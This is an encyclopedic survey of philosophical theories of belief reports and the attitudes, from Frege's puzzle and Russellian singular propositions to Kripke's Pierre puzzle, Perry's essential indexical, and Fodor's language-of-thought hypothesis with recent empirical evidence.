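Fregeans have two good replies. David Kaplan showed in 1969 how to read such a sentence without giving up the change of reference. On his reading, there is some way of thinking that picks out Jill, and Jack believes the proposition that combines it with having won. This leaves open how Jack thinks of Jill, which seems right, since the sentence doesn't specify it. Other Fregeans let the names keep their usual reference and make the verb sensitive to the names' senses, much as "so called" in the Giorgione example is sensitive to which name comes before it. The objection from semantic innocence therefore counts against one part of Frege's theory but not against his account of propositions.

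Reports containing "I" cause more trouble. Suppose Bob Smith says, "Alice believes that I will solve an important problem in physics." If "I" has a sense, it is presumably the way Smith thinks of himself. Alice does not think of Smith that way, and if she did, she would believe that she herself was going to solve the problem. Frege assumed that the usual sense of a word is also the believer's way of thinking, but in this report the two differ.

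The two accounts also differ when one report covers many believers. "Many people believe that Bob Smith will solve an important problem in physics" can be true even if his mother, his students and newspaper readers all think of him differently. A speaker who says this can't be referring to each of those ways of thinking, and probably doesn't know what they are.

A Fregean can loosen the requirement, so that Alice only has to think of Smith in a way suitably related to the one the speaker associates with "I". But it is hard to say what counts as suitable. If any way of thinking of the same man counts, then Lois believes that Clark Kent is strong after all, but if only the same way counts, Smith's report about Alice is false. Most Fregeans think that the right standard lies between these and varies with the purpose of the conversation. This is plausible, but it means that the sense of a name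 no longer settles which reports are true.

The Fregean theory also has difficulty explaining agreement. If Bill says "I am happy" and Lois believes him, there is something that Bill said and Lois believes. But Fregeans distinguish propositions finely enough to separate Lois's beliefs about Superman from her beliefs about Clark Kent, so Bill and Lois seem to have different propositions in mind.

### Russell's propositions and Salmon's guises

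Russell himself thought very few propositions we can grasp contain objects from the outside world. He held that a thing can be part of someone's thought only if that person is *acquainted* with it, and that no one is acquainted with anything they could meet twice without recognising it. This leaves a person's own sense impressions and perhaps their self. On this view, someone who looks at an apple and thinks it is green is thinking that whatever is causing a certain impression is green. Russell therefore agreed with Frege that when someone takes one thing for two, their thoughts must have different parts.

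Later Russellians gave up this restriction. They hold that the proposition that Superman is strong, written ⟨Superman, being strong⟩, consists of Superman himself and the property of being strong. Kaplan called this a *singular proposition*. This account easily explains agreement. Bill's proposition is ⟨Bill, being happy⟩, and Lois believes the same one when she believes him. Smith's mother and his students can likewise share a belief about him, and Alice can believe what Smith reports without thinking of him as "I".

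But ⟨Superman, being strong⟩ is the same proposition as ⟨Clark Kent, being strong⟩, because Superman is Clark Kent. Some Russellians therefore accept that Lois believes that Clark Kent is strong. She also believes that he is not strong, so they have to explain how she can be rational.

Nathan Salmon gave the best-known explanation in *Frege's Puzzle* (1986). He analysed belief as involving three things: a person, a proposition and a *guise*, which is a way in which the person takes the proposition. Write BEL(*A*, *p*, *x*) for "*A* is disposed to agree to *p* when taking it under guise *x*". Then:

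- *A* believes *p* if and only if there is some guise *x* under which *A* grasps *p* and BEL(*A*, *p*, *x*).
- *A* withholds belief from *p* if and only if there is some guise *x* under which *A* grasps *p* and not BEL(*A*, *p*, *x*).

Lois agrees to ⟨Superman, being strong⟩ when she takes it to be about the hero in the cape but not when she takes it to be about the reporter in her office. She therefore both believes the proposition and withholds belief from it. This is consistent because, by Salmon's definitions, someone can withhold belief from a proposition they believe. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares inferring that Lois does not believe the proposition because she rejects it under one guise to inferring that Sally did not walk to school because she did not walk there naked. Premise 4 of the Fregean argument also needs correcting. People are irrational if they believe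 a proposition and its negation *under the same guise*, and Lois does not do this.

Salmon must still explain why "Lois believes that Clark Kent is strong" sounds false. He argues that people confuse what a sentence means with what someone would usually convey by saying it. "John is sober today" is true if John never drinks, but saying it suggests that he is sometimes drunk. Philosophers call such a suggestion an *implicature*. Someone who says that Lois believes that Clark Kent is strong similarly suggests that she would accept the sentence "Clark Kent is strong". Because that suggestion is false, hearers mistakenly think the report is false too.

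However, a hearer can easily work out why "John is sober today" was an odd thing to say, and most people, when asked, will agree that it was true but misleading. Hardly anyone outside philosophy would say the same of the report about Lois. H. P. Grice, who devised the theory of implicature, held that hearers must be able to work out a conversational implicature from what the speaker said. It is doubtful that ordinary speakers could do this if they do not realise that the two reports about Lois mean the same. David Braun, also a Russellian, does not appeal to implicature. He argues that people judge the reports differently simply because "Superman is strong" and "Clark Kent is strong" suggest different things to them.

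Stephen Schiffer objects to the account of rationality. Most people who know the story believe both that Lois believes that Superman is strong and that she does not believe that Clark Kent is strong. If the Russellians are right, these people believe a proposition and its negation. Salmon excused Lois because she has two guises for one man and has not connected them. People who know the story may also think of him in two ways, but they know that Superman is Clark Kent, so the same excuse does not apply to them.

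Jennifer Saul gave the Russellians an argument in 1997 when she pointed out that swapping names can sound wrong even in sentences with no attitude verb. People say "Clark Kent went into the phone booth, and Superman came out", but not "Superman went into the phone booth, and Superman came out". Few philosophers would conclude that the names refer to different things. Saul asked why, if we can dismiss our reaction to the phone booth sentences as a matter of what speakers suggest, we can't do the same with our reaction to the reports about Lois.

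Heck, in *Intuition and the Substitution Argument*, replies that the case against the Russellians need not rest on how the reports sound. Suppose Clark tells Lois over the phone that he is about to cover a school board meeting. Jimmy Olsen then tells her that someone has just seen Superman there, and she hangs up and rushes out. Something in her mind has changed. Salmon would agree, since she now accepts the same proposition under a new guise. People who know Lois need to talk about this change to explain or predict what she does. It would be surprising if English had no sentence for it, and the sentence they use is "Lois believes that Superman is at the meeting". The phone booth sentences are different because we can state the facts in other ways, for example by saying that he went in dressed as a reporter and came out in a cape.

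A Russellian can reply that speakers only need to *convey* which belief Lois has, not use a sentence that means it. They might add a phrase such as "under the name 'Superman'". But people seldom feel the need to, which is some evidence that the plain report already identifies which belief she has. Heck's argument leaves open whether the two beliefs have different contents. It shows at most that reports can distinguish between two states of Lois's mind, and a theory can allow this without Fregean propositions.

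### Reports about a person's notions

Crimmins and Perry (1989) developed such a theory in *The Prince and the Phone Booth*. They kept Russell's singular propositions and semantic innocence, but also wanted to agree with ordinary speakers about which reports are true. Their main example comes from Mark Twain's *The Prince and the Pauper*. Miles Hendon, a penniless nobleman, rescues a boy in rags from a mob and does not bow to him. The boy is Prince Edward. A reader might explain Miles's behaviour by saying he did not believe the boy was of royal blood. The reader might add that Miles, like everyone else in England, believed Edward Tudor was of royal blood. Crimmins and Perry hold that both statements are true, although both concern the same boy and the same proposition.

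Miles has two *notions* of Edward, one formed when he heard of the newborn prince and the other when he saw the boy being attacked. A notion in this sense is a particular thing in one person's mind, so no two people can share one. Crimmins and Perry proposed that someone who reports a belief is usually talking about one of the believer's notions without mentioning it. The report is true only if the believer has a belief with the right content that involves that notion. For Salmon, by contrast, the report is true if the believer accepts the content under at least one guise, whichever guise that is.

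Speakers often talk about things they do not mention. "It's raining" is true or false only of some place, but no word in it refers to a place. Crimmins and Perry call the place an *unarticulated constituent* of what the speaker claims. Changing the words can change this constituent, even if none of them refers to it. Suppose someone in Palo Alto, where it is morning, is on the phone to a friend in London, where it is evening. If she says "It's exactly 11 a.m.", she is talking about the time in Palo Alto, but if she says "It's exactly 8 p.m.", she is talking about the time in London. Replacing "Superman" with "Clark Kent" can likewise change which notion a speaker is talking about, although both names refer to the same man.

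This also helps with a case of Mark Richard's that is hard to explain if the whole problem lies in the words after "believes that". A man on the phone to a woman looks out of his window and sees a runaway steamroller heading for a woman in a phone booth. He waves to warn her, not realising that she is the woman he is talking to. She sees someone waving and says that the man watching her believes she is in danger. He repeats this into the phone, saying "The man watching you believes you are in danger", which is true. But "I believe you are in danger" would seem false if he said it, since he would have denied it himself, even though he is the man watching her and the words after "believe" are the same. Crimmins and Perry explain that with "I" he would be talking about the notion linked to his own use of "you", whereas "the man watching you" directs attention to the notion that is making him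 wave. Their explanation relies on a special rule for reports about oneself, however, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that similar cases can be constructed without "I", using a speaker who doesn't realise that two believers are one person.

Lenny Clapp was one of several philosophers who criticised the theory. He too wanted to keep singular propositions and semantic innocence, which he defended in his thesis, *Seeing Through Opacity* (1994), where he also denied that Fregeans escape the problems that opacity raises. One objection in this debate is that whatever context adds to a sentence's meaning should correspond to something in its grammar. "Believes" seems to relate a believer to what she believes, with no place in the sentence for a notion. Without a requirement of this kind, it is hard to separate what a sentence means from everything a speaker might use it to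 convey. Someone could use "2 + 2 = 4" to signal that he is going to the shops, but nobody would count his going as part of what the sentence means. Crimmins and Perry can answer that their additions are as regular as the location in a report of rain, but critics would say that the grammar of the rain report also needs a hidden place for the location.

To avoid the objection, Richard suggested that the verb "believes" is itself context-sensitive. In each conversation it relates two things, the believer and what is believed, but the conversation sets standards for which words may represent the believer's thoughts. His proposal has trouble with a speaker who, like Lois, unknowingly applies different standards to one person under two names. No single interpretation then meets both standards, so even harmless reports count as false.

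The theory of notions also creates a problem for logic. If the same sentence can be true when it concerns one notion and false when it concerns another, even the inference from "*A* believes that *S*" to "*A* believes that *S*" can fail, as Crimmins and Perry acknowledge. Logicians can accept this for words like "here", where the change of context is obvious, but notions are harder to track. Goodman and Lederman, in *Perspectivism*, accept that the context changes partway through an ordinary sentence such as "Lois knows that Superman flies, but she doesn't know that Clark flies". They add that without limits on such changes, systematic theories of the attitudes would be in trouble.

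### Pierre and London

Fregeans cite the case of Lois Lane as evidence that swapping two names for the same person can turn a true belief report false. In *A Puzzle About Belief* (1979), Kripke argued that the same trouble arises even when nobody swaps names. Pierre grows up in France speaking only French. He hears about a splendid city called "Londres" and comes to accept the sentence "Londres est jolie". Later he moves to a run-down part of London and learns English from his neighbours, without translating from French. He calls the city "London", never connects it with "Londres", and accepts "London is not pretty".

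Kripke needed only two principles to produce the puzzle:

- *Disquotation*: if a normal speaker of a language sincerely accepts a sentence on reflection, then he believes what the sentence expresses.
- *Translation*: if a sentence is true in one language, a correct translation of it into another language is true as well.

"Pierre croit que Londres est jolie" is true by disquotation in French, so "Pierre believes that London is pretty" is true by translation. Pierre also believes that London is not pretty, by disquotation in English. He therefore seems to have contradictory beliefs, although he may be an excellent logician who would never knowingly accept a contradiction. The problem gets worse if we add that a speaker who refuses to accept a sentence does not believe what it expresses. Pierre refuses to accept "London is pretty", so he would then both believe and not believe that London is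 pretty.

Ted Sider notes in a teaching handout that these steps are almost exactly parallel to the usual argument against the view that names contribute only what they name. The main difference is that one of the sentences is in French. Kripke concluded that the case of Lois cannot refute that view, because a similar contradiction follows without assuming it. He offered no solution and said his main thesis was that "the puzzle is a puzzle".

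The puzzle does not depend on translation, because Kripke also gave a version that uses one name in one language. Peter knows of a pianist called Paderewski and a politician called Paderewski, and does not realise that they are the same man. He accepts "Paderewski had musical talent" when thinking of the pianist and rejects it when thinking of the politician.

A Fregean will say that Pierre has two ways of thinking of London and Peter two ways of thinking of Paderewski. This is surely true, and it explains why neither is irrational, but it doesn't settle whether "Peter believes that Paderewski had musical talent" is true. If the name has one sense in English, the sentence should have one truth value. But English speakers don't share the name's sense if it differs for each of Peter's ways of thinking.

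Russellians answer Kripke's question by saying that Pierre believes both that London is pretty and that it is not, under different guises. Peter's case is a problem for their explanation of why reports sound true or false. They held that in Lois's case the choice of name suggests the guise. In Peter's case there is only one name, yet people still hear the same report as true when the talk is of concerts and as false when it is of politics. Something else in the conversation must suggest the guise, which brings Russellians closer to Crimmins and Perry.

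Crimmins and Perry can give a more definite answer. A report about Pierre's childhood stories concerns one of his notions, and a report about his present home concerns the other, so "Pierre believes that London is pretty" can be true in one conversation and false in another. Kripke's principles presuppose that a belief sentence has the same truth value whatever the speaker is talking about, so Crimmins and Perry reject both as general rules. This seems the best treatment of the case, and it fits what people would naturally say, which is that the answer depends on whether one means the city Pierre heard about or the city he lives in.

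McGinn, in *A Puzzle about Desire (and Intention etc.)*, extends the example to states that lead more directly to action. In this version, Pierre reads a French book about Kensington and wants to visit "Londres", then reads an English book about Hackney and wants not to visit "London". By the desire version of disquotation, he both wants and does not want to go to the same city. Knowing which name is on a ticket would help someone predict whether he will buy it.

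### The shopper who was making a mess

Perry had earlier raised a problem about beliefs that people express with "I". In *The Problem of the Essential Indexical* (1979), he tells how he once followed a trail of sugar round a supermarket, looking for the shopper with the torn sack to tell him he was making a mess. The trail grew thicker with each trip round the aisle. At last he realised that he was that shopper, and he stopped and saw to his own sack.

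Perry's beliefs must have changed when he stopped following the trail, and Sider, in *Perry on the Essential Indexical*, asks what changed. Perry would have expressed his new belief as "I am making a mess". An *indexical* is a word such as "I", "here" or "now", whose reference depends on who uses it, where and when. Perry claimed that the indexical is essential to the explanation. If we replace "I" with "John Perry" or "the only bearded philosopher in the shop", we no longer explain why he stopped, unless we add that he believed that *he* was John Perry or the bearded philosopher, which again uses an indexical.

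The case is hard for a Russellian to explain. Suppose Perry had seen a man with a leaking sack in a mirror at the end of the aisle and had not recognised himself. He would have believed, of that man, that he was making a mess, and he would have gone on pushing his cart. Yet the proposition he believed would have been ⟨Perry, making a mess⟩, the same one he believed later. So the singular proposition does not account for the change in his behaviour.

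A Fregean can say that Perry came to think of himself in a new way, but must then say what that way is. It can't be a description, because Perry might fail to realise that the description fits him, whichever one we choose. Frege wrote in 1918 that everyone is presented to himself in a special and primitive way, in which he is presented to no one else. If so, nobody else can grasp what Perry believes when he thinks "I am making a mess", although Frege's propositions were supposed to be open to everyone.

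Perry's solution was to distinguish what a person believes from the *belief state* the person is in. If two shoppers with torn sacks each think "I am making a mess", they are in the same belief state, and both will stop and tidy their sacks. But they believe different propositions, because each proposition contains a different shopper. Conversely, a clerk who sees Perry and thinks "He is making a mess" believes the same proposition as Perry but is in a different state, and will tap him on the shoulder. Kaplan had described the meaning of indexicals in a similar way. The word "I" follows the same rule for everyone, that it refers to whoever is speaking, so it refers to different people when different people say it.

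The problem also arises with beliefs about time. In another of Perry's examples, a professor wants to be on time for a meeting and believes all morning that it starts at noon. He sits in his office without moving, then suddenly gets up because he has come to believe that it is starting *now*.

The American philosopher David Lewis thought that a belief could still have a single object if that object was not a proposition. In "Attitudes *De Dicto* and *De Se*" (1979), he used Perry's case of a madman, Heimson, who believes that he is David Hume. Suppose that everything in Heimson's head matches what was in Hume's. They seem to believe the same thing, which each would express as "I am Hume", but only Hume is right. If what they both believed were an ordinary proposition, it would be true for both or false for both.

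Lewis proposed that to believe something is to *self-ascribe* a property, that is, to take oneself to have it. Hume and Heimson have in common that they both self-ascribe the property of being Hume, which only Hume has. Ordinary beliefs about the world fit the same pattern. Someone who believes that the earth moves self-ascribes the property of living in a world where the earth moves. On this view, Perry stopped because he came to self-ascribe the property of making a mess, and the other shopper with a torn sack stopped for the same reason.

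Lewis supported the proposal with a story about two gods. One lives on the tallest mountain and throws down manna, and the other lives on the coldest mountain and throws down thunderbolts. Each knows every true proposition about their world. Lewis thought that each could still fail to know which of the two gods he is. If so, there is something to know besides which propositions are true. Some philosophers doubt that a god who can see the whole world could fail to know whether he is the one throwing the manna, and someone who rejects the story has less reason to accept the proposal.

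Self-ascription also explains how Lois's beliefs can be consistent. She self-ascribes the property of having seen a caped hero who is strong and of sharing an office with a different man who is not, and someone could have this property. But Lewis's view, like Frege's, makes agreement hard to explain. If Perry tells the clerk "I am making a mess" and the clerk believes him, the clerk should not self-ascribe the property of making a mess. Lewis has to say that the clerk self-ascribes some other property, such as being in a shop with a man who is making one. Perry's distinction explains their agreement better, since he and the clerk believe the same proposition in different ways, but it gives up the idea that what people believe is enough to explain what they do.

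In *The Inessential Indexical* (2013), Herman Cappelen and Josh Dever deny that there is a special problem here and argue that the shopper is just another Frege case. When Lois learns that the man at the next desk is Superman, her behaviour changes too, and "She realised that the man at the next desk was at the next desk" would not explain the change. Yet nobody concludes from this that "Superman" is an essential name. If substitution fails in all explanations of this kind, then its failure with "I" is no evidence that "I" is special.

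Cappelen and Dever also argue that people could act without any first-person belief. Suppose that François believes that François is about to be shot, wants François not to be shot, and ducks. Perry's followers will object that these attitudes would not make him duck if he had forgotten that he was François. Cappelen and Dever reply that an explanation of an action always leaves out some background conditions, and that François need only be the kind of agent who performs the desirable acts he is able to perform.

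In *Are There Essential Indexicals?*, Perry (2022) explains what he meant by "essential indexicals" and maintains that, in that sense at least, there are some. Cappelen and Dever seem right that the shopper's story, taken alone, shows no more than the story of Lois. The case of François is less convincing. If his beliefs about "François" can make him move his own limbs without any further belief about who François is, then that name does for him what Perry thought "I" does for everyone else. An amnesiac François who read in a newspaper that François was about to be shot would feel sorry for the man but would not try to protect himself, because he would not know that he was François.

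## The view that believing is having a sentence in the head

Salmon's guises, Crimmins and Perry's notions and Perry's belief states can all differ when the proposition believed is the same, but none of these philosophers had to say what guises, notions or belief states are. In the 1970s the American philosophers Jerry Fodor and Hartry Field gave a definite answer. They proposed that people think in an inner *language of thought*, often called Mentalese, and that someone who believes something has a sentence of this language stored in the brain. The sentence is a pattern in the nervous system, much as a sentence on a computer is a pattern in its memory. If they are right, Lois fails to connect Superman with Clark Kent because of which inner sentences she has, and the logical puzzle about substitution is at least partly a question for psychology.

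The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Language of Thought Hypothesis* states the theory in a formula. For each attitude *A*, such as believing or wanting, there is a psychological relation *A\** such that:

- *X* *A*s that *p* exactly when *X* stands in the relation *A\** to some inner representation *S* with the meaning that *p*.

Philosophers say that when a person believes something, the relevant sentence *S* is in their "belief box", a metaphor for what the sentence does. A sentence in the belief box serves as a premise in reasoning and guides the person in satisfying desires. The same sentence in the "desire box" makes the person try to bring about what it describes. A thirsty man with an inner sentence meaning that there is juice in the fridge will go to the fridge if the sentence is in his belief box, but may go to the shop if it is only in his desire box.

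The formula divides the problem in two. Psychologists can investigate what it takes for a sentence to work as a belief, while philosophers of language ask what gives the sentence its meaning. Fodor thought that an inner sentence expresses a proposition, so on his view a believer is related to both the sentence and the proposition. Field used only inner sentences and their meanings, without propositions.

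### How the form of a sentence can guide thought

Frege's propositions are outside space and time. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers usually assume that such abstract things cannot cause anything, so it is unclear how believing one could make somebody go to a fridge. An inner sentence is physical, so it can be a cause. But its effects must also fit its meaning, and nothing in the brain reads the sentence to find out what it means.

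Fodor's explanation came from logic and computing. Logicians can state rules of inference that mention only the shapes of sentences. For example, if *P* and IF *P* THEN *Q* are both in the belief box, *Q* may be added. A machine can follow this rule by comparing shapes, without access to what *P* and *Q* are about, yet if the first two sentences are true, the third is too. Fodor argued that thinking can therefore be a physical process and still be largely rational. This partly answers the complaint that Davidson left the mental side of an event with no causal role, because the form of an inner sentence is a physical feature that corresponds to its meaning.

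The theory also explains what Fodor called the *systematicity* of thought. Anyone who can think that John loves Mary can also think that Mary loves John. If the first thought is an inner sentence with separate parts for John, Mary and loving, the thinker only has to rearrange those parts to form the second. Someone who can think that John loves Mary may still be unable to think that whales are mammals. Inference is systematic in the same way, since someone who can infer *P* from *P* AND *Q* can do so whatever *P* and *Q* are. Frege and Russell had also held that propositions have parts, but Fodor claimed that the state in the thinker's head has parts too.

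### Two inner names for one man

In Heck's story about Lois, she hears that Clark is at a school board meeting and does nothing, but rushes out when she hears that Superman is there. Suppose that she wants to meet Superman, so that MEET(SUPERMAN) is in her desire box, where the capitals stand for words of her inner language. Suppose also that her planning follows this rule:

- If MEET(*n*) is in the desire box and AT(*n*, *place*) is in the belief box, with the same name *n* in both, form an intention to go to *place*.

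When Clark rings, AT(CLARK, MEETING) enters Lois's belief box. The rule compares names by their shape, and CLARK has a different shape from SUPERMAN, so the rule does not fire and she stays where she is. Jimmy's news adds AT(SUPERMAN, MEETING). The names now match, so the rule fires and she leaves.

If Lois had learned who Clark was before he rang, her belief box would also have contained SUPERMAN = CLARK. She could then have replaced one inner name with the other, derived AT(SUPERMAN, MEETING) and left without waiting for Jimmy. The logical rule for identity works in Lois's head as it does in a textbook, but it applies only to sentences, so the fact that Superman is Clark makes no difference to her reasoning until she has an identity sentence. The same account explains why she is not irrational to hold both STRONG(SUPERMAN) and NOT STRONG(CLARK). They cannot both be true, but she cannot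 detect the conflict from their form.

Kripke's Peter thinks Paderewski the pianist and Paderewski the politician are two people, so he needs two inner names for the man, although he has only one in English. Fodor accepted this in his later work. It means that we cannot infer a person's inner vocabulary from the words they speak. It also raises the question of what makes Peter's inner names two rather than one. If they count as two only because he can rationally doubt that the pianist is the politician, they do not explain that doubt. Fodor has to say that they differ physically in Peter's brain, which nobody yet knows how to test.

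The theory explains Lois's actions better than it explains what people say about her beliefs. Fodor came to hold that an inner name means just the thing it names. AT(CLARK, MEETING) then means that Superman is at the meeting, so by the formula above Lois believed this before Jimmy told her. *Reference and naturalism* raises the same difficulty with Pierre, whose beliefs about London are inconsistent on this view of meaning. Fodor can accept the inconsistency, because Pierre's inner sentences contain different names for London and he could not discover the conflict by logic alone. But Fodor's inner sentences now play the role of Salmon's guises, and like Salmon he must explain why ordinary speakers think such belief reports are false.

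### Twin Earth

If people's thinking depends only on the form of their inner sentences, it is hard to see what difference it makes what those sentences are about. Hilary Putnam's 1975 thought experiment illustrates the difficulty. Twin Earth is a planet just like Earth, except that the liquid in its rivers and taps is XYZ, a different compound that looks and tastes like H₂O. Before anyone knew chemistry, a man on Earth called Oscar could have had a double on Twin Earth who was internally identical to him, ignoring the water in their bodies. Both would have said "Water quenches thirst", but Oscar would have been thinking about H₂O and his double about XYZ, since these are the liquids they had each seen and drunk. Putnam concluded that what people mean is not settled by what is in their heads.

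The same can happen with thoughts about a person. In *Collected Papers, Volume 1*, Stich (2011) imagines a double of himself who says "Eisenhower played golf". Stich nearly shook Eisenhower's hand during the 1956 election campaign, but the double has never come across Eisenhower, so the double's belief is not about him.

Twin Earth is the reverse of a Frege case. Lois has two inner names for one man, and she acts differently depending on which one her belief contains. Oscar and his double have the same inner name for two different liquids, but both reach for a glass when thirsty. In both cases the behaviour varies with the form of the inner sentence, not with what it is about. Stich concluded in 1983 that a science of the mind should describe inner sentences by their form and ignore their meaning.

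Fodor wanted to keep meaning in psychology. In *Psychosemantics* (1987) he distinguished the *broad content* of a thought, which depends on the thinker's surroundings, from its *narrow content*, which Oscar shares with his double. He identified narrow content with a function *f* from surroundings to broad contents:

- *f*(Earth) = that H₂O quenches thirst
- *f*(Twin Earth) = that XYZ quenches thirst

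Oscar and his double have the same *f*, but *f* gives their thoughts different broad contents because they live in different places. Kaplan's rule for "I" works in much the same way, picking out a different person for each speaker. Fodor could then appeal to a kind of content the two men share to explain why both reach for a glass.

But a function of this kind is neither true nor false, and no ordinary sentence expresses it, because any sentence we use is already about something. Fodor admitted that he was offering, in a sense, a "no content" account of narrow content. He added, in a passage that Stich quotes, that he was prepared to give Stich "everything except what he wants". Stich could fairly reply that any inner sentence, described only by its form, would be about different things in different places. If narrow content is no more than this, it adds little to the sentence's form.

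By *The Elm and the Expert* (1994), Fodor had decided that psychology could do without narrow content. There is no XYZ, so the laws of psychology need not cover people who drink it. Frege cases such as Oedipus do happen, but Fodor argued that they must be exceptional. People who were regularly ignorant of the identities that mattered to their plans would regularly fail to get what they wanted, and on the whole people succeed. Psychological laws hold only other things being equal, so Fodor could state them in terms of what people's beliefs are about and treat Oedipus as an accident. This is a reasonable view of laws, but it does not explain why Oedipus married Jocasta, which anyone who knows the story can do. To explain that, Fodor still relied on the difference between two inner representations of her.

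Some psychologists have kept a version of narrow content. Carey (2011) argues in *Precis of the origin of concepts* that some of the inferences a person draws with a concept help determine its content. Psychologists would then have to separate these inferences from the ones that only reflect the person's beliefs about the thing, which is hard. Lois would infer "can fly" from "is Superman", but it is not obvious whether this inference is part of her concept of Superman or only reflects something she has noticed about him.

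Others reject the assumption that only form affects thinking. If someone intends to walk to the grocery store, the fact that her intention is about the grocery store and not the post office seems relevant to where she goes. Tyler Burge, Christopher Peacocke and others hold that the meaning of an inner symbol can influence what happens to it, even if nothing in the head interprets the symbol. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares this to a baseball's momentum, which helps to break a window although the window does not represent the momentum. The view is most plausible for logical symbols, since a symbol that means "and" should take part in different inferences from one that means "or". But both sides accept that a logical inference goes the same way whatever the names in it stand for, so this reply does not by itself show that what a name stands for, such as Superman or H₂O, affects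 the reasoning.

### Beliefs with no sentence behind them

Most people believe that there are no elephants on Jupiter, but very few had a sentence to that effect in their heads before someone mentioned it. A person has infinitely many beliefs of this sort, and a brain cannot store infinitely many sentences. Fodor answered by limiting the theory to attitudes that take part in causing a thought or an action, a restriction he summed up in the slogan "No Intentional Causation without Explicit Representation". The belief about elephants plays no such part until the question comes up, and by then the person will have formed the sentence.

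This deals with the elephant example, but other unstored beliefs seem to explain what people do. A woman who walks across her kitchen believes the floor will hold her, which seems to be why she doesn't test it with her foot. Fodor must say either that she has a sentence about the floor in her head or that her walking is just a habit, which her belief does not explain. Either is possible, but people do explain her confidence by her belief.

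Daniel Dennett made a related objection in a 1977 review of Fodor's first book on the subject. The designer of a chess program complained that a rival program "thinks it should get its queen out early". This was useful to know, because an opponent could count on chasing the queen around the board. The program contained many explicit representations, but none of them meant anything like "I should get my queen out early". The tendency came from all its calculations taken together. Dennett saw no reason to expect human beliefs to be more directly connected to what is stored in the head.

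Fodor replied by distinguishing the sentences a system processes from the rules by which it processes them. Lois's planning rule need not be written anywhere in her head, since it may just be the way her brain operates. Some rules have to be like this, because if a thinker had to consult a stored sentence before applying any rule, she would need a further rule for applying that sentence, and so on forever. The chess program represents the positions of the pieces but never consults an instruction to bring out the queen, so Fodor's theory gives no reason to expect it to store one.

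The reply shows that the program is no counterexample to Fodor's restricted theory, but the designer may still have been right to speak of what the program thinks. People often talk about each other in the same way, for instance when they say a colleague thinks he is indispensable, and they can predict a good deal from it. If many of the beliefs people attribute to each other are like this, Fodor's theory covers less of ordinary psychology than it first appeared to.

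### Maps and mental files

A different objection is that beliefs involve inner representations that are not sentences. David Armstrong, and later David Braddon-Mitchell and Frank Jackson, suggested that they are more like maps. Most psychologists now accept that rats find their way about using internal maps of their surroundings. Maps are also systematic in their own way, because anyone who can draw the church north of the pub can draw the pub north of the church. The argument from "John loves Mary" therefore supports representations with parts that can be rearranged, but those parts need not be words.

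Maps are poorly suited to representing logically complicated beliefs. Someone can believe that if the tenor does not sing, then either there will be a different conductor or the concert will be cancelled. No map represents this, since the negation of a map is not a map, and neither is a disjunction of two maps. The usual response is that people think in several formats, and Fodor himself allowed for images alongside sentences.

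A map can represent a Frege case. Pierre might have a mental map with one dot for the pretty city he heard about and another for the ugly one he lives in, though both dots stand for London. The explanation requires two representations of one thing, and it does not seem to matter much whether they are words.

This is the idea behind *mental files*, which François Recanati developed in a 2012 book of that name. A file holds information that a person takes to be about one thing. Lois has one file containing "wears a cape" and "can fly", and another containing "works at the next desk". On Recanati's view, these files play the role of Frege's ways of thinking. The planning rule can then work without inner names. Under that rule, Lois goes to the meeting only if "I want to meet him" and "is at the meeting" are in the same file. Learning that Clark is Superman links the two files, so information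 can pass between them.

A file is about the thing its information comes from, whether or not that information is correct. Lois's file on Clark would still be about him if everything in it were false. The theory is a less demanding version of Fodor's because it does not require the information to be in sentences. A file might hold a remembered face and the sound of a voice. This helps explain how people keep track of individuals, but the theory leaves a good deal unexplained. The thirsty man who wants water and refuses H₂O needs two files for one substance, so there must be files for substances as well as for people and objects. And files alone do not explain how someone reasons from "if Superman is busy, Lois will wait" to a conclusion about Lois.

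### The recent evidence

Quilty-Dunn, Porot and Mandelbaum (2022), in *The best game in town*, argue that the case for a language of thought has grown stronger since Fodor first made it. They do not claim that all thinking is in sentences. They list six features that tend to go together in a language-like format:

- separate parts for separate things;
- parts that stay the same whatever role they play, as "John" does in "John loves Mary" and "Mary loves John";
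- a division into subject and predicate;
- logical words such as "not" and "or";
- use in many kinds of inference;
- abstract content, such as *bottle* without any particular shape or colour.

They then look for these features in places where one might not expect a language, including vision, animals, infants and snap judgements.

Their main example from vision is the *object file*, a simple record that the visual system keeps of an object as it moves. In a 2013 experiment by Brady and colleagues, people's memory of whether a book had been open did not depend on whether they remembered its colour. In other experiments, people attached a remembered feature to the wrong object. Quilty-Dunn and colleagues argue that these results are to be expected if the record has separate symbols for the object and for each of its features. In a picture of a pink square, by contrast, the same part represents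 both the pink and the square. Object files also seem to store more than appearances. People respond faster to a feature if they have just seen it on the same object, and this still happens when they first see a picture of an apple and then read the word "apple". It does not happen with words that are merely associated, such as "bread" and "butter".

In a commentary published with *The best game in town*, the philosopher Ned Block objects that these experiments test what people remember after looking, and that seeing itself is more like having a picture. For example, a striped disc appears to have less contrast when it is surrounded by a ring whose stripes line up with its own. The effect disappears if people see the disc and the ring one after the other and have to remember the first. Quilty-Dunn and colleagues reply that people use the same object files to follow moving objects, which is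 clearly a visual task. Even if Block is right, his objection hardly weakens Fodor's theory, which was about belief.

The evidence on logical words is more disputed. In a test that Mody and Carey published in 2016, an experimenter hides a sticker in one of two cups and another sticker in one of two other cups, then shows the child that one cup is empty. The other cup in that pair must contain a sticker, because the sticker is in one cup or the other and is not in the empty one. Children of two and a half usually fail to pick that cup, while five-year-olds do fairly well. An African grey parrot called Griffin chose the right cup on nearly every trial of a similar test, and olive baboons had some success. Quilty-Dunn and colleagues take the animal results as evidence that some animals have inner symbols for "or" and "not".

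Carey has a simpler explanation for most of these results. She proposes that young children and baboons imagine one hiding place for each reward and treat it as certain. They should then choose the sure cup about half the time, which is roughly what they do. *Do Monkeys and Young Children Understand Exclusive “Or” Relations?* adds that the baboons seemed to infer that a reward was in the second place when it was not in the first, but not that it was absent from the second when it was in the first.

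Quilty-Dunn, Porot and Mandelbaum reply in *The language-of-thought hypothesis as a working hypothesis in cognitive science* (2023) that Griffin chose correctly far more than half the time, and that the cup tests demand a lot of memory. When Alderete and Xu used transparent gumball machines, which leave less to remember, three-year-olds chose the machine that was certain to give the right gumball about 90 per cent of the time. This is a good reply about three-year-olds, but they can already talk, so it leaves open whether a creature without a public language has an inner word for "or".

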